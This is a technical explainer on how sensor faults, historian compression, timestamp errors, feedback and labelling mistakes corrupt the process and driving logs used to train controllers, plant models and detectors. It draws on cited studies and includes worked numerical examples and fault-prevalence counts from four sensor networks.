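# Sensor faults, cyber-physical attacks and annotation errors in the training data of control systems

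## How measurements become training data, and what corruption means

A control system keeps a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, the temperature of a reactor or the gap between a car and the car ahead, near a target value. Engineers long built such systems mainly from physical equations and hand tuning. Increasingly, they also fit controllers, plant models and attack detectors to process logs from factories and utilities and driving logs from vehicles. Errors in these logs carry over into whatever is fitted to them. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) names three sources of such errors: broken sensors, tampering with signals or stored files, and wrong labels.

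### The feedback loop

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a basic control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, which changes the physical process, also called the plant. The sensor then measures the plant again, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes between milliseconds and minutes.

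Plants do not always run in closed loop. In open-loop operation the settings stay fixed whatever the sensor reads, and in manual mode a human makes the decisions. The difference matters to anyone who later learns from the log, because in a closed loop each reading helps determine what the plant does next, so a wrong reading can push the plant into a state it would not otherwise have reached. Loops can also be nested, with one setting the target for another, so the effects of a wrong reading can spread between them.

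### From the sensor to the dataset

Take a tank with a set point of 0.80 metres, and follow one reading of its level.

A gauge near the bottom of the tank turns water pressure into a small electrical current. Dirt or cold can plug the pressure tap, and operating conditions can change so that the gauge's calibration no longer fits them. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide by academic and industrial practitioners, lists both as common problems in plant data. A converter then turns the current into a number. A wrong scaling constant shifts every number, and a level above the converter's range is recorded as the top of the range. The controller may smooth or clip the number before passing it on. On the network, the message can be delayed, lost or altered by an intruder.

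The measurements then go to the historian, the database in which a plant keeps its time-stamped data. The historian also stores events, alerts and alarms, and lower-level historians often feed a plant-wide one, according to MITRE's *Data Historian*, an entry in a public catalogue of industrial attack techniques. Collector software sits between the source and the historian. According to GE's *System Components*, a manual for one commercial product, that product's collectors hold data while the connection is down and forward them afterwards, can adjust time stamps, and apply a first round of compression. Compression here generally means discarding readings that the software could closely reconstruct from their neighbours. This is harmless for a chart on an operator's screen, but may be a problem for a model of fast dynamics because the small movements are lost. Siang and colleagues report that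 many plants have switched compression off as storage became cheap, but that it can still affect the older stretches of a multi-year export.

Whoever then exports the data has to choose a time grid and a way to fill the gaps between stored values, either by holding the last value or by drawing a straight line to the next. If a laboratory tests a product once a week and the analyst asks for hourly data, the export will contain 168 rows for each real test. Siang and colleagues warn that a tag, the historian's name for one stored series, may look like a raw measurement but hold a calculated value that the control system has filtered, clipped or spliced together.

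Errors also arise when measurements are recorded with the wrong time. Equipment from different vendors keeps different clocks, and unless someone synchronises them, a valve can appear to respond before its command. The problem is worse for laboratory samples. Commonly, the operator flips a switch to mark when a sample is taken, and the result comes back hours or days later. If the operator flips the switch too early or too late, a correct laboratory value is paired with the wrong process readings.

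Preprocessing meant to remove bad rows can also remove good ones. A common rule drops any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. Siang and colleagues point out that this rule may not work when a plant has several operating modes, because both the mean and the standard deviation shift. A filter that discards low feed rates to exclude shutdowns will also discard low values from other periods, which may be the only record of a real upset.

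In the last step, a person or a script labels stretches of the log as normal, faulty or under attack, using alarm logs and operators' notes. Mistakes at this stage do not affect the running plant, but they can corrupt the data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, describe how attack data can enter an archive of supposedly normal operation when a label is missing, an event window is set at the wrong time, or someone merges two exports carelessly.

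Several models may use the same record. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, describes machine learning at each layer of a plant's network. Field devices supply training data, some local controllers run small pre-trained models, and historian data are used to predict when equipment will need maintenance. Bad data from one sensor can therefore reach models run by people who have never seen that sensor.

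Driving logs become training data in a similar way, but with different hardware. Cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors record the surroundings and the car's movement, while the vehicle's internal network supplies steering, throttle and brake signals. Software aligns these recordings in time and space. A dirty lens, a bent bracket or a lagging clock can introduce errors. At 20 metres per second, a lag of 50 milliseconds misplaces the car by a metre. Engineers then cut the log into scenes, and people or labelling programs draw boxes around road users and classify them. They can miss a pedestrian, misplace a box or call a cyclist a motorcyclist. One difference from the factory is that a human driver looks at the road and not at the logged camera image, so a fault in the recording camera corrupts the log without changing the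 driving. When software drives from the same camera, the fault changes both the log and the driving.

### What engineers fit to these records

System identification means estimating a mathematical model of a plant from its recorded inputs and outputs. King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems*, give a standard version. The dataset holds the plant's state x and its control input u at regular instants k, and the learner looks for the matrices F and G that make

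Σₖ ‖F xₖ + G uₖ − xₖ₊₁‖²

as small as possible. From the fitted model it then computes the controller with the lowest total cost. In this sum nearly every state appears twice, once as the result of a step and once as the start of the next, so one false reading spoils two terms.

Direct data-driven control computes a controller from recorded data without estimating a model first. Behavioural cloning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed dataset, but one that includes rewards, and searches for a policy that would earn higher rewards. Pandian and Baheri note that it cannot check a suspicious record against the world, because it runs no new trials.

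The remaining kinds of learner do not control anything. A normal-only detector is an anomaly detector trained on data that its builders assume show only normal operation. It raises an alarm when new data differ too much from the patterns in the training data. A perception model turns images or laser scans into a list of objects and their positions, and it usually learns from labels assigned by people or software.

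### Corruption and what resembles it

Corruption means a difference between the content of a training record and what was true of the plant, vehicle or scene, beyond ordinary measurement noise. Cause and intent play no part in the definition. Poisoning is the narrower term, for corruption that someone introduces in order to change what a learner takes from the data. (Usage varies. Pandian and Baheri count sensor faults as a source of "data poisoning" too.)

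Ordinary measurement noise does not count as corruption, but the boundary between them is partly a convention. A thermometer with a specified error of 0.2 degrees is working properly if it reads 80.1 when the true temperature is 80.0, but not if it reads 85. A slow drift starts within the noise and has no clear point at which it exceeds it, so any count of drifting readings depends on where the analyst set the boundary.

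A real disturbance is a different matter, though on a graph the two can look alike. Suppose a plant's deviation from its normal level shrinks by a fifth every minute:

xₜ = 0.8 xₜ₋₁ + wₜ,  yₜ = xₜ + eₜ

Here x is the true deviation, y the recorded one, w a disturbance to the plant and e an error in the record. If the plant starts at zero and there is no noise, a single disturbance of 10 produces the log 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, as the plant recovers. If the plant never moves but one reading is wrong by 10, the log shows 10, 0, 0, 0. Statisticians call the first case an innovation outlier and the second an additive outlier. *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) treats this as the most important distinction between outliers in time series. According to the paper, the usual aim is to ignore additive outliers as far as possible and to detect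 innovation outliers as fast as possible, because an innovation outlier means something has happened in the system.

The pattern reverses in the residuals, the differences between each measurement and the model's prediction. The correct model predicts 0.8 times the previous reading, so the real disturbance gives residuals of 10, 0, 0. The single false reading gives 10, −8, 0 because it also distorts the next minute's prediction. *Subsample-Based Estimation under Dynamic Contamination* (2026) states more generally that in autoregressive series, where each value depends on earlier ones, a real shock spreads through the observed levels but stays local in the residuals, while a false reading does the opposite.

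Corruption can't be defined by these signatures, because a faulty sensor or a patient attacker could produce the readings 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 while the plant did not change. *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"* (2026) makes the general point that more than one outlier process can always generate the same contaminated series. The definition therefore has to refer to what was true of the plant, even where nobody can recover that from the log.

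Plant faults, like disturbances, are real events that an accurate log should show. When a pump wears out and the flow falls, a log that shows the falling flow is accurate. Practitioners often have to consider plant problems and data problems together. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) lists sensor failures, data transmission problems, plant shutdowns and upsets as possible reasons for poor estimates from a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity the plant cannot easily measure online. The list is useful for finding a cause, but using it to decide which rows to delete would remove records of shutdowns and upsets that really happened.

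Accurate data can also mislead. Siang and colleagues retell an example from the control engineer John MacGregor about a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling. Sending more condensed liquid back into the top of the column, the reflux, makes the product purer. In logs from normal operation, however, high reflux goes with low purity, because operators and the controller raise the reflux whenever purity drops. An analyst who ignored this feedback would wrongly conclude from flawless records that reflux lowers purity. A method that accounts for the feedback or an experiment on the plant can help prevent this mistake, but data cleaning cannot.

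### Three hard cases

When an attacker opens a valve and the log shows the valve open and the tank draining, the record is accurate. It may even be useful for system identification, since plants at a steady state reveal little about their dynamics. The record becomes a problem if somebody files it under "normal operation". A normal-only detector is trained on the assumption that all its training data is normal, so including this record implicitly labels the attack as normal, even though the valve readings are correct.

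Suppose the level sensor now sticks at 0.50 metres. Because this reading is below the set point of 0.80 metres, the controller opens the inlet and keeps it open. If inflow exceeds outflow by 20 litres a minute for ten minutes, in a tank with a floor area of one square metre, the water rises by 20 centimetres while the logged level stays at 0.50 metres. The logged valve position and flows are correct, but because the logged level is wrong, a model fitted to these rows will understate the effect of inflow on level.

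Whether the same rows are suitable for behavioural cloning, which trains a model to imitate the controller, depends on where the error entered. The controller received a reading of 0.50 from the faulty sensor and opened the valve, so the log correctly shows how it responds to that reading. If the sensor had worked and an intruder had later changed the stored level in the historian, the log would pair the controller's action with a reading it never received, and the example would be false for behavioural cloning too.

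The last case is a true record with a false label, such as a sharp image of a cyclist marked "pedestrian", or an ordinary hour of plant data marked "attack". The false label harms a perception model or detector trained on it, but doesn't affect system identification that uses only inputs and outputs. Whether a dataset is corrupt can therefore depend on which columns the learner uses.

### The contamination fraction

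The contamination fraction is the share of a dataset that is corrupted. It means little unless its unit is stated. The unit may be a single reading, a time step (all the readings taken at one moment), a window of consecutive steps, or a trajectory (a whole sequence of states, actions and outcomes).

If a time step holds d readings and each is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026, *Cellwise Outliers*). With 5% of readings wrong, 51% of time steps contain at least one wrong reading when there are 14 variables, and 97% do when there are 70.

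Independence is a strong assumption for sensors, which tend to fail for a stretch of time rather than for single readings. Ozbek and colleagues use a water-treatment dataset that has 44 variables after preprocessing. One of their detectors reads windows of 30 time steps and counts a window as attacked if any step in it is attacked. The table uses those dimensions for a hypothetical log of 100,000 time steps, with a window starting at every possible step. In every row, 1% of the readings are wrong, either exactly or on average.

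| How the wrong readings are spread | Time steps affected | Windows affected |
|---|---|---|
| Singly and at random over all variables and times | 36% | over 99.9% |
| All 44 variables at once, at random moments | 1% | 26% |
| All 44 variables at once, in one unbroken stretch | 1% | 1% |
| One variable only, in one unbroken stretch | 44% | 44% |

Trajectories stretch the range further. Pandian and Baheri write their dataset as a mixture,

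p(τ) = (1 − α) p_clean(τ) + α p_bad(τ),

where τ is a trajectory and α the contamination fraction. An α of 0.2 means that one trajectory in five is bad, and leaves open how much of each bad trajectory is wrong. If trajectories run for 1,000 steps and every bad one has a single false step, then 0.02% of the steps are false. If the bad ones are false throughout, the figure is 20%.

The denominator of a contamination rate can also vary. Ozbek and colleagues set a contamination budget of up to 10% of the clean training pool. When they add attack samples, the pool grows, so a 10% budget makes up 9.09% of the final set. When they add noise to existing samples instead, the pool stays the same size and the same budget makes up 10%.

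## Kinds of sensor fault and the records they leave

A sensor fault is an unintended malfunction that makes a sensor's readings depart from the quantity it measures. Most of the common faults can be described as changes to the formula for a healthy sensor, y(t) = x(t) + e(t), where x(t) is the true value at time t, y(t) is the logged value and e(t) is ordinary measurement noise. The formulas below for bias, gain error, drift and stuck values follow *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, a study by Balaban, Saxena and other researchers from NASA and an industrial partner.

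| Fault | Recorded value | Look in a log |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | y(t) = x(t) + b + e(t) | Normal shape, shifted up or down by a constant |
| Gain error | y(t) = a·x(t) + e(t) | Normal shape, with swings too large or too small |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + b(t) + e(t) | Normal shape on a slowly moving baseline |
| Stuck value | y(t) = c, sometimes with noise | Flat line |
| Spike | y(t) = x(t) + s + e(t) at one moment only | A point far from its neighbours |
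| Raised noise | y(t) = x(t) + k·e(t), with k above 1 | A thicker, rougher trace |
| Saturation | y(t) = x(t) + e(t), cut off at limits L and U | Peaks or troughs flattened at the same level |
| Dropout, last value held | y(t) = y(s), where s is the time of the last reading received | Flat line, then a jump |
| Timestamp error | y(t) = x(t − d) + e(t) | Right shape, early or late compared with other columns |

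These formulas are simplifications, and real faults can be messier. *Sensor Faults*, by Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, reports that low batteries caused a combination of raised noise and constant readings in the temperature sensors of a network at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. Most of the faults in the table can also come and go, as when a loose wire makes contact only some of the time. Balaban and colleagues added simulated faults to recordings from a working actuator because, they note, few recorded examples of real sensor faults exist and a particular fault is hard to cause on purpose.

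The names are not standard either, so two studies that count "noise" or "spikes" may be counting different things. Balaban and colleagues use "noise" to mean that the signal has disappeared, leaving only random numbers. Sharma and colleagues use it when the readings merely become more variable. They also define a spike as a sharp change between two successive readings, whereas Jombo, Zhang and Lu (2024), in *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, describe spikes that recur at regular intervals.

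*Sensor data quality*, a systematic review of 57 publications by Teh, Kempa-Liehr and Wang, found that most of them dealt with missing data, outliers, bias and drift. This reflects what researchers study and is only weak evidence of how often each fault occurs in a plant. The review also excluded camera images and moving sensors, so it is of limited use for vehicles.

### Faults that keep a normal pattern

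Bias, gain error and drift are usually calibration faults, in which the rule for converting the sensor's physical signal into a number no longer fits the sensor. Balaban and colleagues give causes for each type of device. A thermocouple measures temperature at the junction of two metals. If the bond between the junction and a hot surface degrades, the junction can be cooler than the surface, which causes a bias. A piezoelectric sensor produces a voltage when a force squeezes its crystal. If the crystal starts to detach from its mounting, less of the force reaches it and the readings shrink in proportion, which is a gain error. A resistance thermometer that spends a long time at high temperature can drift by several degrees a year.

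Sharma and colleagues separate faults such as a constant offset from those that make readings look abnormal. An outdoor thermometer with a constant offset still records warm afternoons and cold nights. The offset can affect every reading in a deployment, so the log may contain no correct readings for comparison.

Simple checks miss a constant bias. Sharma and colleagues test one rule based on how fast the readings change and another based on their standard deviation within a short window. Adding the same amount to every reading, whether 2 degrees or 200, changes neither measure. A gain error of 5% makes each day's swing 5% larger, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between days. A drift of 3 degrees a year adds less than a hundredth of a degree a day. Sharma and colleagues call detecting calibration faults an open problem when neither the true value nor a model of what the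 sensor should read is available.

Jombo and colleagues list two more faults that can leave a plausible record. With hysteresis, the reading depends on past values as well as the present one. For example, a gauge may read a little low while the level rises and a little high while it falls. With crosstalk, the sensor also responds to something it is not supposed to measure. If a pressure sensor responds slightly to heat, the recorded pressure is x(t) + k·z(t), where x is the true pressure and z is the temperature. A model fitted to that log may learn a link between temperature and pressure that exists only in the instrument. Averaging over more data won't remove this error, because it varies with the plant's temperature.

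### Faults that look abnormal

A sensor may stick because its float jams, its software freezes or its converter fails. Its readings can still vary, because electronics further along the line can add noise to the stuck value. Sharma and colleagues flag a constant fault when the standard deviation within a window is exactly zero, a rule that would miss a stuck sensor with a little electrical noise.

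In a complete loss of signal, the sensor's output falls to zero, and the logged value depends on the scaling. Many industrial transmitters use a current of 4 milliamperes for the bottom of their range and 20 for the top. If the wire breaks on a transmitter that covers levels from 0 to 2 metres, the current drops to zero and a straight-line conversion records −0.5 metres, which is obviously not a real level. But if the software replaces impossible values with the last good one, the record looks much more believable.

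Holding the last value is also a common response to a network failure. Suppose the level in a tank rises by 2 centimetres a minute and the connection is down for 15 minutes. In a log with one row a minute, the level stays the same for 14 steps and then jumps by 30 centimetres. The average rate of rise is still right, but all 15 steps are wrong, and a model that predicts one minute ahead is trained on those steps.

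Spikes can come from short circuits or software errors in communication and logging. Some loggers also write a code such as −999 for a missing reading, which becomes a spike if an export treats it as a number. Sharma and colleagues show one humidity sensor reading at roughly three times the level of the rest.

Noise often rises when a sensor gets too little power. In another of their examples, an accelerometer's vibration readings became visibly more variable when its supply fell below 5 volts. Jombo and colleagues also list poor grounding and electromagnetic interference as causes. If the extra noise averages to zero, daily means remain usable long after the noise has hidden fast changes in the signal.

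Saturation happens when the true value goes beyond the sensor's range, often because someone chose the wrong range for the job. A thermometer that stops at 100 °C records both 105 °C and 130 °C as 100 °C. The readings below the limit are accurate, so only a small share of the log may be wrong, but that share covers the most extreme conditions the plant has been through. It is also the only data from which a model can learn how the plant behaves when it overheats.

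### Timestamp errors

With a timestamp error, the log pairs a correct value with the wrong time. The resulting error is roughly the delay multiplied by how fast the quantity is changing. For a moving vehicle,

position error = speed × delay,

so at 30 metres per second a delay of 0.1 seconds gives an error of 3 metres. A parked car has no error at all. In the same way, a plant that runs at a steady state can have badly set clocks for years without much harm to its data, and the trouble appears in the start-ups and upsets that reveal the most about its dynamics.

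When readings enter the log late, their error changes sign as the measured quantity reverses direction. Suppose a reactor heats up at 2 °C a minute and its temperature is logged three minutes late. The logged temperature is then 6 °C too low during heating, and 6 °C too high when the reactor cools at the same rate. A gauge with hysteresis would leave a similar record.

A model of the plant is usually unaffected if every clock is wrong by the same amount, but timing differences between columns matter. When a measurement of the distance between two cars is late, the error depends on their relative speed. If one car follows another at the same speed, a late lidar measurement of the gap is still about right. If the car ahead is parked, a car approaching at 30 metres per second closes the gap by 3 metres during a delay of 0.1 seconds. Software that adds the late measurement to the approaching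 car's current position will place the parked car 3 metres too far ahead on its map.

Delays can vary over time. A clock that runs fast by 50 parts per million gains about 4.3 seconds a day. If the system corrects it every midnight, the error grows through the day and then vanishes, so an analyst who checks the alignment just after midnight will miss it.

Sensors that report at different rates add a smaller error of the same kind. In *Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection in Drones*, Roshanski, Roshanski and Kalech (2024) worked with about 17 hours of real drone flights, in which different sensors recorded at different frequencies, and note that such data often have gaps from network failures. If a barometer reports ten times a second in a table with a hundred rows a second, and each reading is held until the next, some rows are 0.09 seconds out of date. For a drone climbing at 5 metres per second,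 the height error is up to 45 centimetres.

### Changes made by the logging system

A log can also be wrong when the sensor, clock and network all work, because many historians compress their data and later fill the gaps with straight lines. AVEVA, which makes the widely used PI historian, describes a method called swinging door compression. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, explain how it works:

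1. Start from the last stored reading and mark one point above it and one below it, each at a distance D that the engineer has chosen.
2. As new readings arrive, draw a line from each mark so that the two lines enclose all of them. These lines are the "doors".
3. When the doors have to open wider than parallel to take in a new reading, store the reading before it and start again from there.

Suppose D = 0.5 and the readings, taken once a minute, are 70.0, 70.4, 69.7, 70.3, 70.1 and 72.0. The first five fit between the doors and the sixth doesn't, so the historian stores 70.0 and 70.1 and discards the three readings between them. Anyone who later exports the data gets 70.0, 70.025, 70.05, 70.075 and 70.1 for the first five readings, which is a steady rise, although the original signal moved up and down. None of the rebuilt values is off by more than 0.5, the limit the engineer set.

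Thornhill and colleagues measured the effect by compressing three uncompressed flow records from BP plants, each with 1,024 readings at ten-second intervals. Compression reduced the variance and shifted the mean slightly, which matters because engineers look for small shifts in flow data to detect leaks. Two of the records came from processes that tested as linear, but both tested as nonlinear once the compression factor, the ratio of original to stored readings, reached 4. A common measure of control quality also got worse, because compression introduces predictable straight lines, whereas a well-tuned loop leaves little predictable variation. The compression error was correlated with the compressed signal, so a learner can't treat it as independent noise.

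Thornhill and colleagues suggest using data compressed by a factor of up to 3 with caution, and not using more heavily compressed data for this sort of analysis. This is a rule of thumb based on three records. They also show how to estimate the factor from the data. Each reading on a straight line is exactly halfway between its neighbours, so an analyst can count how often this happens. They applied the test to an industrial export with 21 tags and found factors of up to 94, with only five tags at 3 or below. Those figures are probably too low, because the export used a longer time interval than the original sampling.

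In a Saudi Aramco study, *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) applied swinging door compression to simulated signals of 1,000 points. With thresholds based on each signal's variability, the data historian would keep 32 points of a smooth temperature signal and 331 of a vibration signal. Compression understated the standard deviation by 8%, and overly aggressive compression hid 35% of brief anomalies.

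The same team then trained forecasting models on raw and compressed data. On compressed temperature data, the average error of one classical time-series model rose by 67%, while linear regression and two tree-based methods scored much better than on the raw data. Faqehi and colleagues suggest that compression may act as feature engineering. Another possible explanation, consistent with the point about predictability in the BP records, is that a model can forecast a straight line well without capturing anything about how the plant behaves.

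Data compression can also make a working sensor look stuck. The trade magazine Control Global describes historians that still have a compression setting of 1% from when storage was expensive, and that record any smaller change as a flat line. If the instrument spans 200 °C and the setting is a percentage of that span, changes of up to 2 °C disappear from the record.

Filling gaps with straight lines causes a different problem. Suppose the stored readings are 70 °C at 12:00 and 80 °C at 12:10, and the whole change happened at 12:09. The interpolated value for 12:05 is 75 °C, which includes half of a change that had not yet happened. If an operator opened a steam valve at 12:09, the log shows the temperature rising before the valve opened. A forecasting model trained on these rows gets inputs calculated from later readings, and will do worse in live use. Holding the last value avoids this,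 but the change then appears a minute late.

### How feedback disguises a fault

In a closed loop, the controller reacts to the faulty reading, and its reaction can hide the fault. Many controllers use integral action, which sums the difference between the set point and the reading over time and adjusts the output until the difference is zero. When such a loop settles, the reading equals the set point whether or not the sensor is right. The true value settles at the set point minus b if the sensor has a bias b, or at the set point divided by a if it has a gain error a.

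Suppose a tank's true temperature is 20 °C plus 1 °C for each percent of heater power, and the set point is 70 °C. With an accurate sensor, the loop holds the set point at 50% power. Now the sensor starts to read 2 °C low, perhaps because a thermocouple has come loose. The table shows where the tank settles under three kinds of control. The proportional controller starts from 50% power and adds 4 percentage points for each degree the reading is below the set point.

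| Heater control | True temperature | Logged temperature | Logged power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50% | 70 °C | 68 °C | 50% |
| Proportional only | 71.6 °C | 69.6 °C | 51.6% |
| With integral action | 72 °C | 70 °C | 52% |

With fixed power, an operator can see the whole bias in the temperature column. With proportional control, only 0.4 °C of it is visible. With integral action, none of it is: the tank is 2 °C too hot, but the logged temperature is exactly on target, and the only trace of the fault is that the heater uses 52% power instead of 50%.

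The model a learner fits to this log depends on its assumptions. A learner that uses only this one point and takes the surroundings to be at 20 °C calculates a gain of (70 − 20)/52, or 0.96 °C per percent. The true gain is 1, so the estimate is about 4% too low. Another learner might have data from set points of 60, 70 and 80 °C, at which the heater uses 42%, 52% and 62%. A line through these points has a slope of exactly 1 and meets zero power at 18 °C, so this learner estimates the gain correctly but puts the offset 2 °C too low. Its model will predict the faulty sensor's readings perfectly, but will be wrong by 2 °C once the sensor is replaced.

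A healthy sensor could have produced the same log if the room had cooled from 20 °C to 18 °C, since the controller would also have settled at a reading of 70 °C and 52% power. Real control loops do shift their power like this without a sensor fault. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) reports that, in a laboratory kit that held two heaters at 40 °C, one heater used more power on average under a controller with integral action than under one without it. The paper attributes this to the ability of integral action to adjust to changes such as room temperature. Without a separate record of the room temperature, an analyst cannot tell whether extra heater power in a log came from a cold room or a biased sensor.

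The record also depends on how quickly the bias develops. If it appears suddenly, the reading dips and then recovers as the heater catches up, which looks like a brief disturbance. If it develops over months, the controller cancels each small step as it comes, so the logged temperature stays at 70 °C while the power rises from 50% to 52%. PharmTech (2006), a trade magazine for drug manufacturers, warns that drift in a control sensor usually does not show up on displays, chart recorders or alarms, and that a company may only find out after product quality has suffered. It recommends installing a second, independent sensor, which in the tank would read 72 °C.

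A more sophisticated controller cannot replace that second source of information. Integral action corrects a constant actuator error, such as a heater that always delivers 2% less than commanded, because the error changes the true temperature and a healthy sensor measures that change. But for loops with one input and one output, Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007) report in *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias* that the standard feedback arrangement cannot bring the true value to the set point when there is both an actuator offset and a sensor bias.

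Knowing how much control effort the plant should need can substitute for a second sensor. Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer*, simulated an electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen by passing a current through water. When they added a fault to the current sensor, the measured current followed the set point but the true current did not. Hydrogen production is proportional to the true current, so at a set point of 20 amperes, for example, a sensor that reads 2 amperes high would cut production by a tenth while the logged current stayed at the set point.

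Their remedy uses the ratio between the controller's output and the current, which in steady operation depends on the supply voltage. The method takes this ratio from a fault-free period and rescales it whenever the voltage changes. It treats any remaining mismatch as a sensor fault and subtracts its estimate of the fault from the reading. In simulations, it estimated faults of 2 and −4 amperes well, and the true current returned to its target. The method has not yet been tried on a real test bench, and it requires a known supply voltage. If the electrolyser aged and needed a different output for the same current, the mismatch would look the same as a sensor fault, much as the effect of a cold room does in the tank example.

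Feedback also changes the effects of the other faults. If a sensor sticks exactly at the set point, the measured error is zero and the controller makes no corrections, so the log appears to show perfect control while the true temperature drifts. If it sticks below the set point, integral action drives the heater to full power. Increased sensor noise makes the controller change heater power rapidly, so the true temperature also fluctuates more, although by less than the logged temperature if the tank is slow to respond.

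### Vehicle sensors

The same formulas apply to vehicles, though geometry often changes the size of the error. If a camera or lidar is slightly misaligned, the angular error is a constant bias, but the position error grows with distance. An object at range R appears shifted sideways by R × tan(angle), so one degree shifts an object 10 metres away by 17 centimetres and one 50 metres away by 87 centimetres. When the camera and lidar are misaligned with each other, software that combines their data may assign a pedestrian's laser points to the wall behind. Delay has a similar effect when the car turns. At 20 degrees per second, a lag of 0.1 seconds rotates the scene by 2 degrees and shifts an object 50 metres away by 1.75 metres, and any box an annotator draws on such data has the same shift.

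Wheel-speed sensors count rotations, and software multiplies the rate of rotation by an assumed tyre radius. A worn tyre with a radius 2% smaller turns faster at the same road speed, so the recorded speed is about 2% too high. Cruise control masks this gain error, as the heater controller masks a bias. With the set speed at 30 metres per second, the log shows 30 while the car travels at 29.4. A locked wheel on ice is a more obvious failure, since the sensor reads zero while the car slides.

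A satellite positioning receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing radio signals. Near tall buildings, some signals reach a car's receiver only after bouncing off a wall, and each extra ten nanoseconds of travel adds about 3 metres to the measured distance. The error can last for several seconds and changes as the car moves past the building, so it behaves neither like a constant bias nor like independent noise. In a tunnel, the signal drops out. The system may then hold the last position or estimate a new one from wheel speed, and the recorded path can jump when the car comes out.

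Dirt on a lens covers the same part of every image, so some of the pixels are in effect stuck at one value. Fog shortens the range of a lidar, and raindrops can reflect its pulses and create points where there is no object. Points lost to fog may be more dangerous than false points from rain, because if the software stores "no reflection" as "empty space", it records a truck hidden by fog as open road. Bad weather also tends to affect several sensors at once, so two cameras that agree in heavy rain may both be wrong.

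## How common sensor faults are and how much data they spoil

The share of a log that sensor faults spoil depends on how often they occur and how long they last. Sharma and colleagues measured this share in four wireless sensor networks that monitored a city's weather, an island, a laboratory and a lake. About one reading in 10,000 was faulty in one network, while the worst sensor in another was wrong 35% of the time.

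### Counts from four networks

The study looked for spikes, raised noise, and constant values far from a sensor's normal range. It used four kinds of detector. The simplest applies the two rules already described, on rate of change and standard deviation. Another predicts a sensor's reading t₁ from a neighbour's reading t₂,

t̂₁ = m₁ + (c/v)(t₂ − m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two sensors' averages, c is the covariance between them and v is the variance of the neighbour's readings. It flags t₁ if the prediction misses by more than a threshold. A forecasting method predicts each reading from the sensor's own recent past and from its readings a day earlier. Finally, a hidden Markov model learns from labelled examples to assign each reading to a state such as "day", "night" or "noise fault".

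Only one of the networks had data that suited all four detectors.

| Network | Readings examined | Detectors | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensorScope | Temperature at 64 outdoor weather stations, every 30 seconds for six months | All four | About 0.01%, all spikes |
| Great Duck Island | Light, humidity and pressure at 15 stations, every 5 minutes for three months | Rules, neighbour | About 0.05% of light readings and less for the others, nearly all spikes |
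| Intel laboratory, Berkeley | Temperature at 54 sensors, about every 30 seconds for five weeks | Rules, forecast, Markov model | 20–25%, noise and constant values |
| Lake Fulmor | Chlorophyll at 9 buoys, every 10 seconds for about a day | Rules | 15–35% at the affected buoys, noise and constant values |

(The study's introduction calls the Berkeley recording three months long and puts the affected share at close to 20%. The dates it gives later cover about five weeks, and its summary table has the higher figure.)

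The two networks with the most bad data had few separate faults. At Berkeley, the temperature sensors produced only six spikes in the whole recording. Nearly all the bad data came from one event near the end, when the batteries ran down at about the same time and the sensors kept reporting. On the lake, a defective converter board affected four of the nine buoys, and one of them reported chlorophyll levels four to five times too high. Sharma and colleagues conclude that faults are relatively infrequent, but a fault can corrupt a significant share of the data if nobody detects it promptly.

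The percentage of bad data also depends on the length of the recording. At the worst buoy, 35% of a day is a little over eight hours, which would be 0.1% of a year-long log. An average also doesn't show where in the recording the bad data are. A training set from the first two weeks at Berkeley would contain almost none of the faulty readings, while one from the last few days would be mostly faulty.

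These shares exclude readings that never arrived. At Berkeley, only half of the expected readings reached the base station. On Great Duck Island, each of the 15 stations lost more than 60% of its readings on at least 18 days.

### How far to trust the counts

Nobody knew the true temperature at the SensorScope stations, so Sharma and colleagues identified faulty readings by eye and with the rule for spikes, then checked how well the other detectors matched this list. The list contained only 0.01% of all readings. The Markov model detected 35% of the listed readings and the neighbour method 70%. Forecasting one reading ahead detected 97%, but it also wrongly flagged 0.02% of all readings, about two false alarms for every faulty reading. Forecasting up to an hour ahead wrongly flagged 3% of all readings, so using that method alone to measure how common faults are would give an answer about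 300 times too high.

The counts can also be too low. When the team added weak noise to 100 consecutive readings of real lake data, neither the rules nor the neighbour method detected any of it. The study also didn't count calibration faults, so a weather station that read 2 degrees too high for all six months would not have raised SensorScope's 0.01%.

Some of the flagged readings may have been correct. In *On the Prevalence of Sensor Faults in Real-World Deployments*, an earlier version of the study, Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan (2007) concede that by "sensor fault" they mean a reading that looks anomalous by eye or in a statistical test. They had confirmed a malfunction in one case, the converter on the lake. They thought the other readings were probably faults too, because other teams had seen similar ones.

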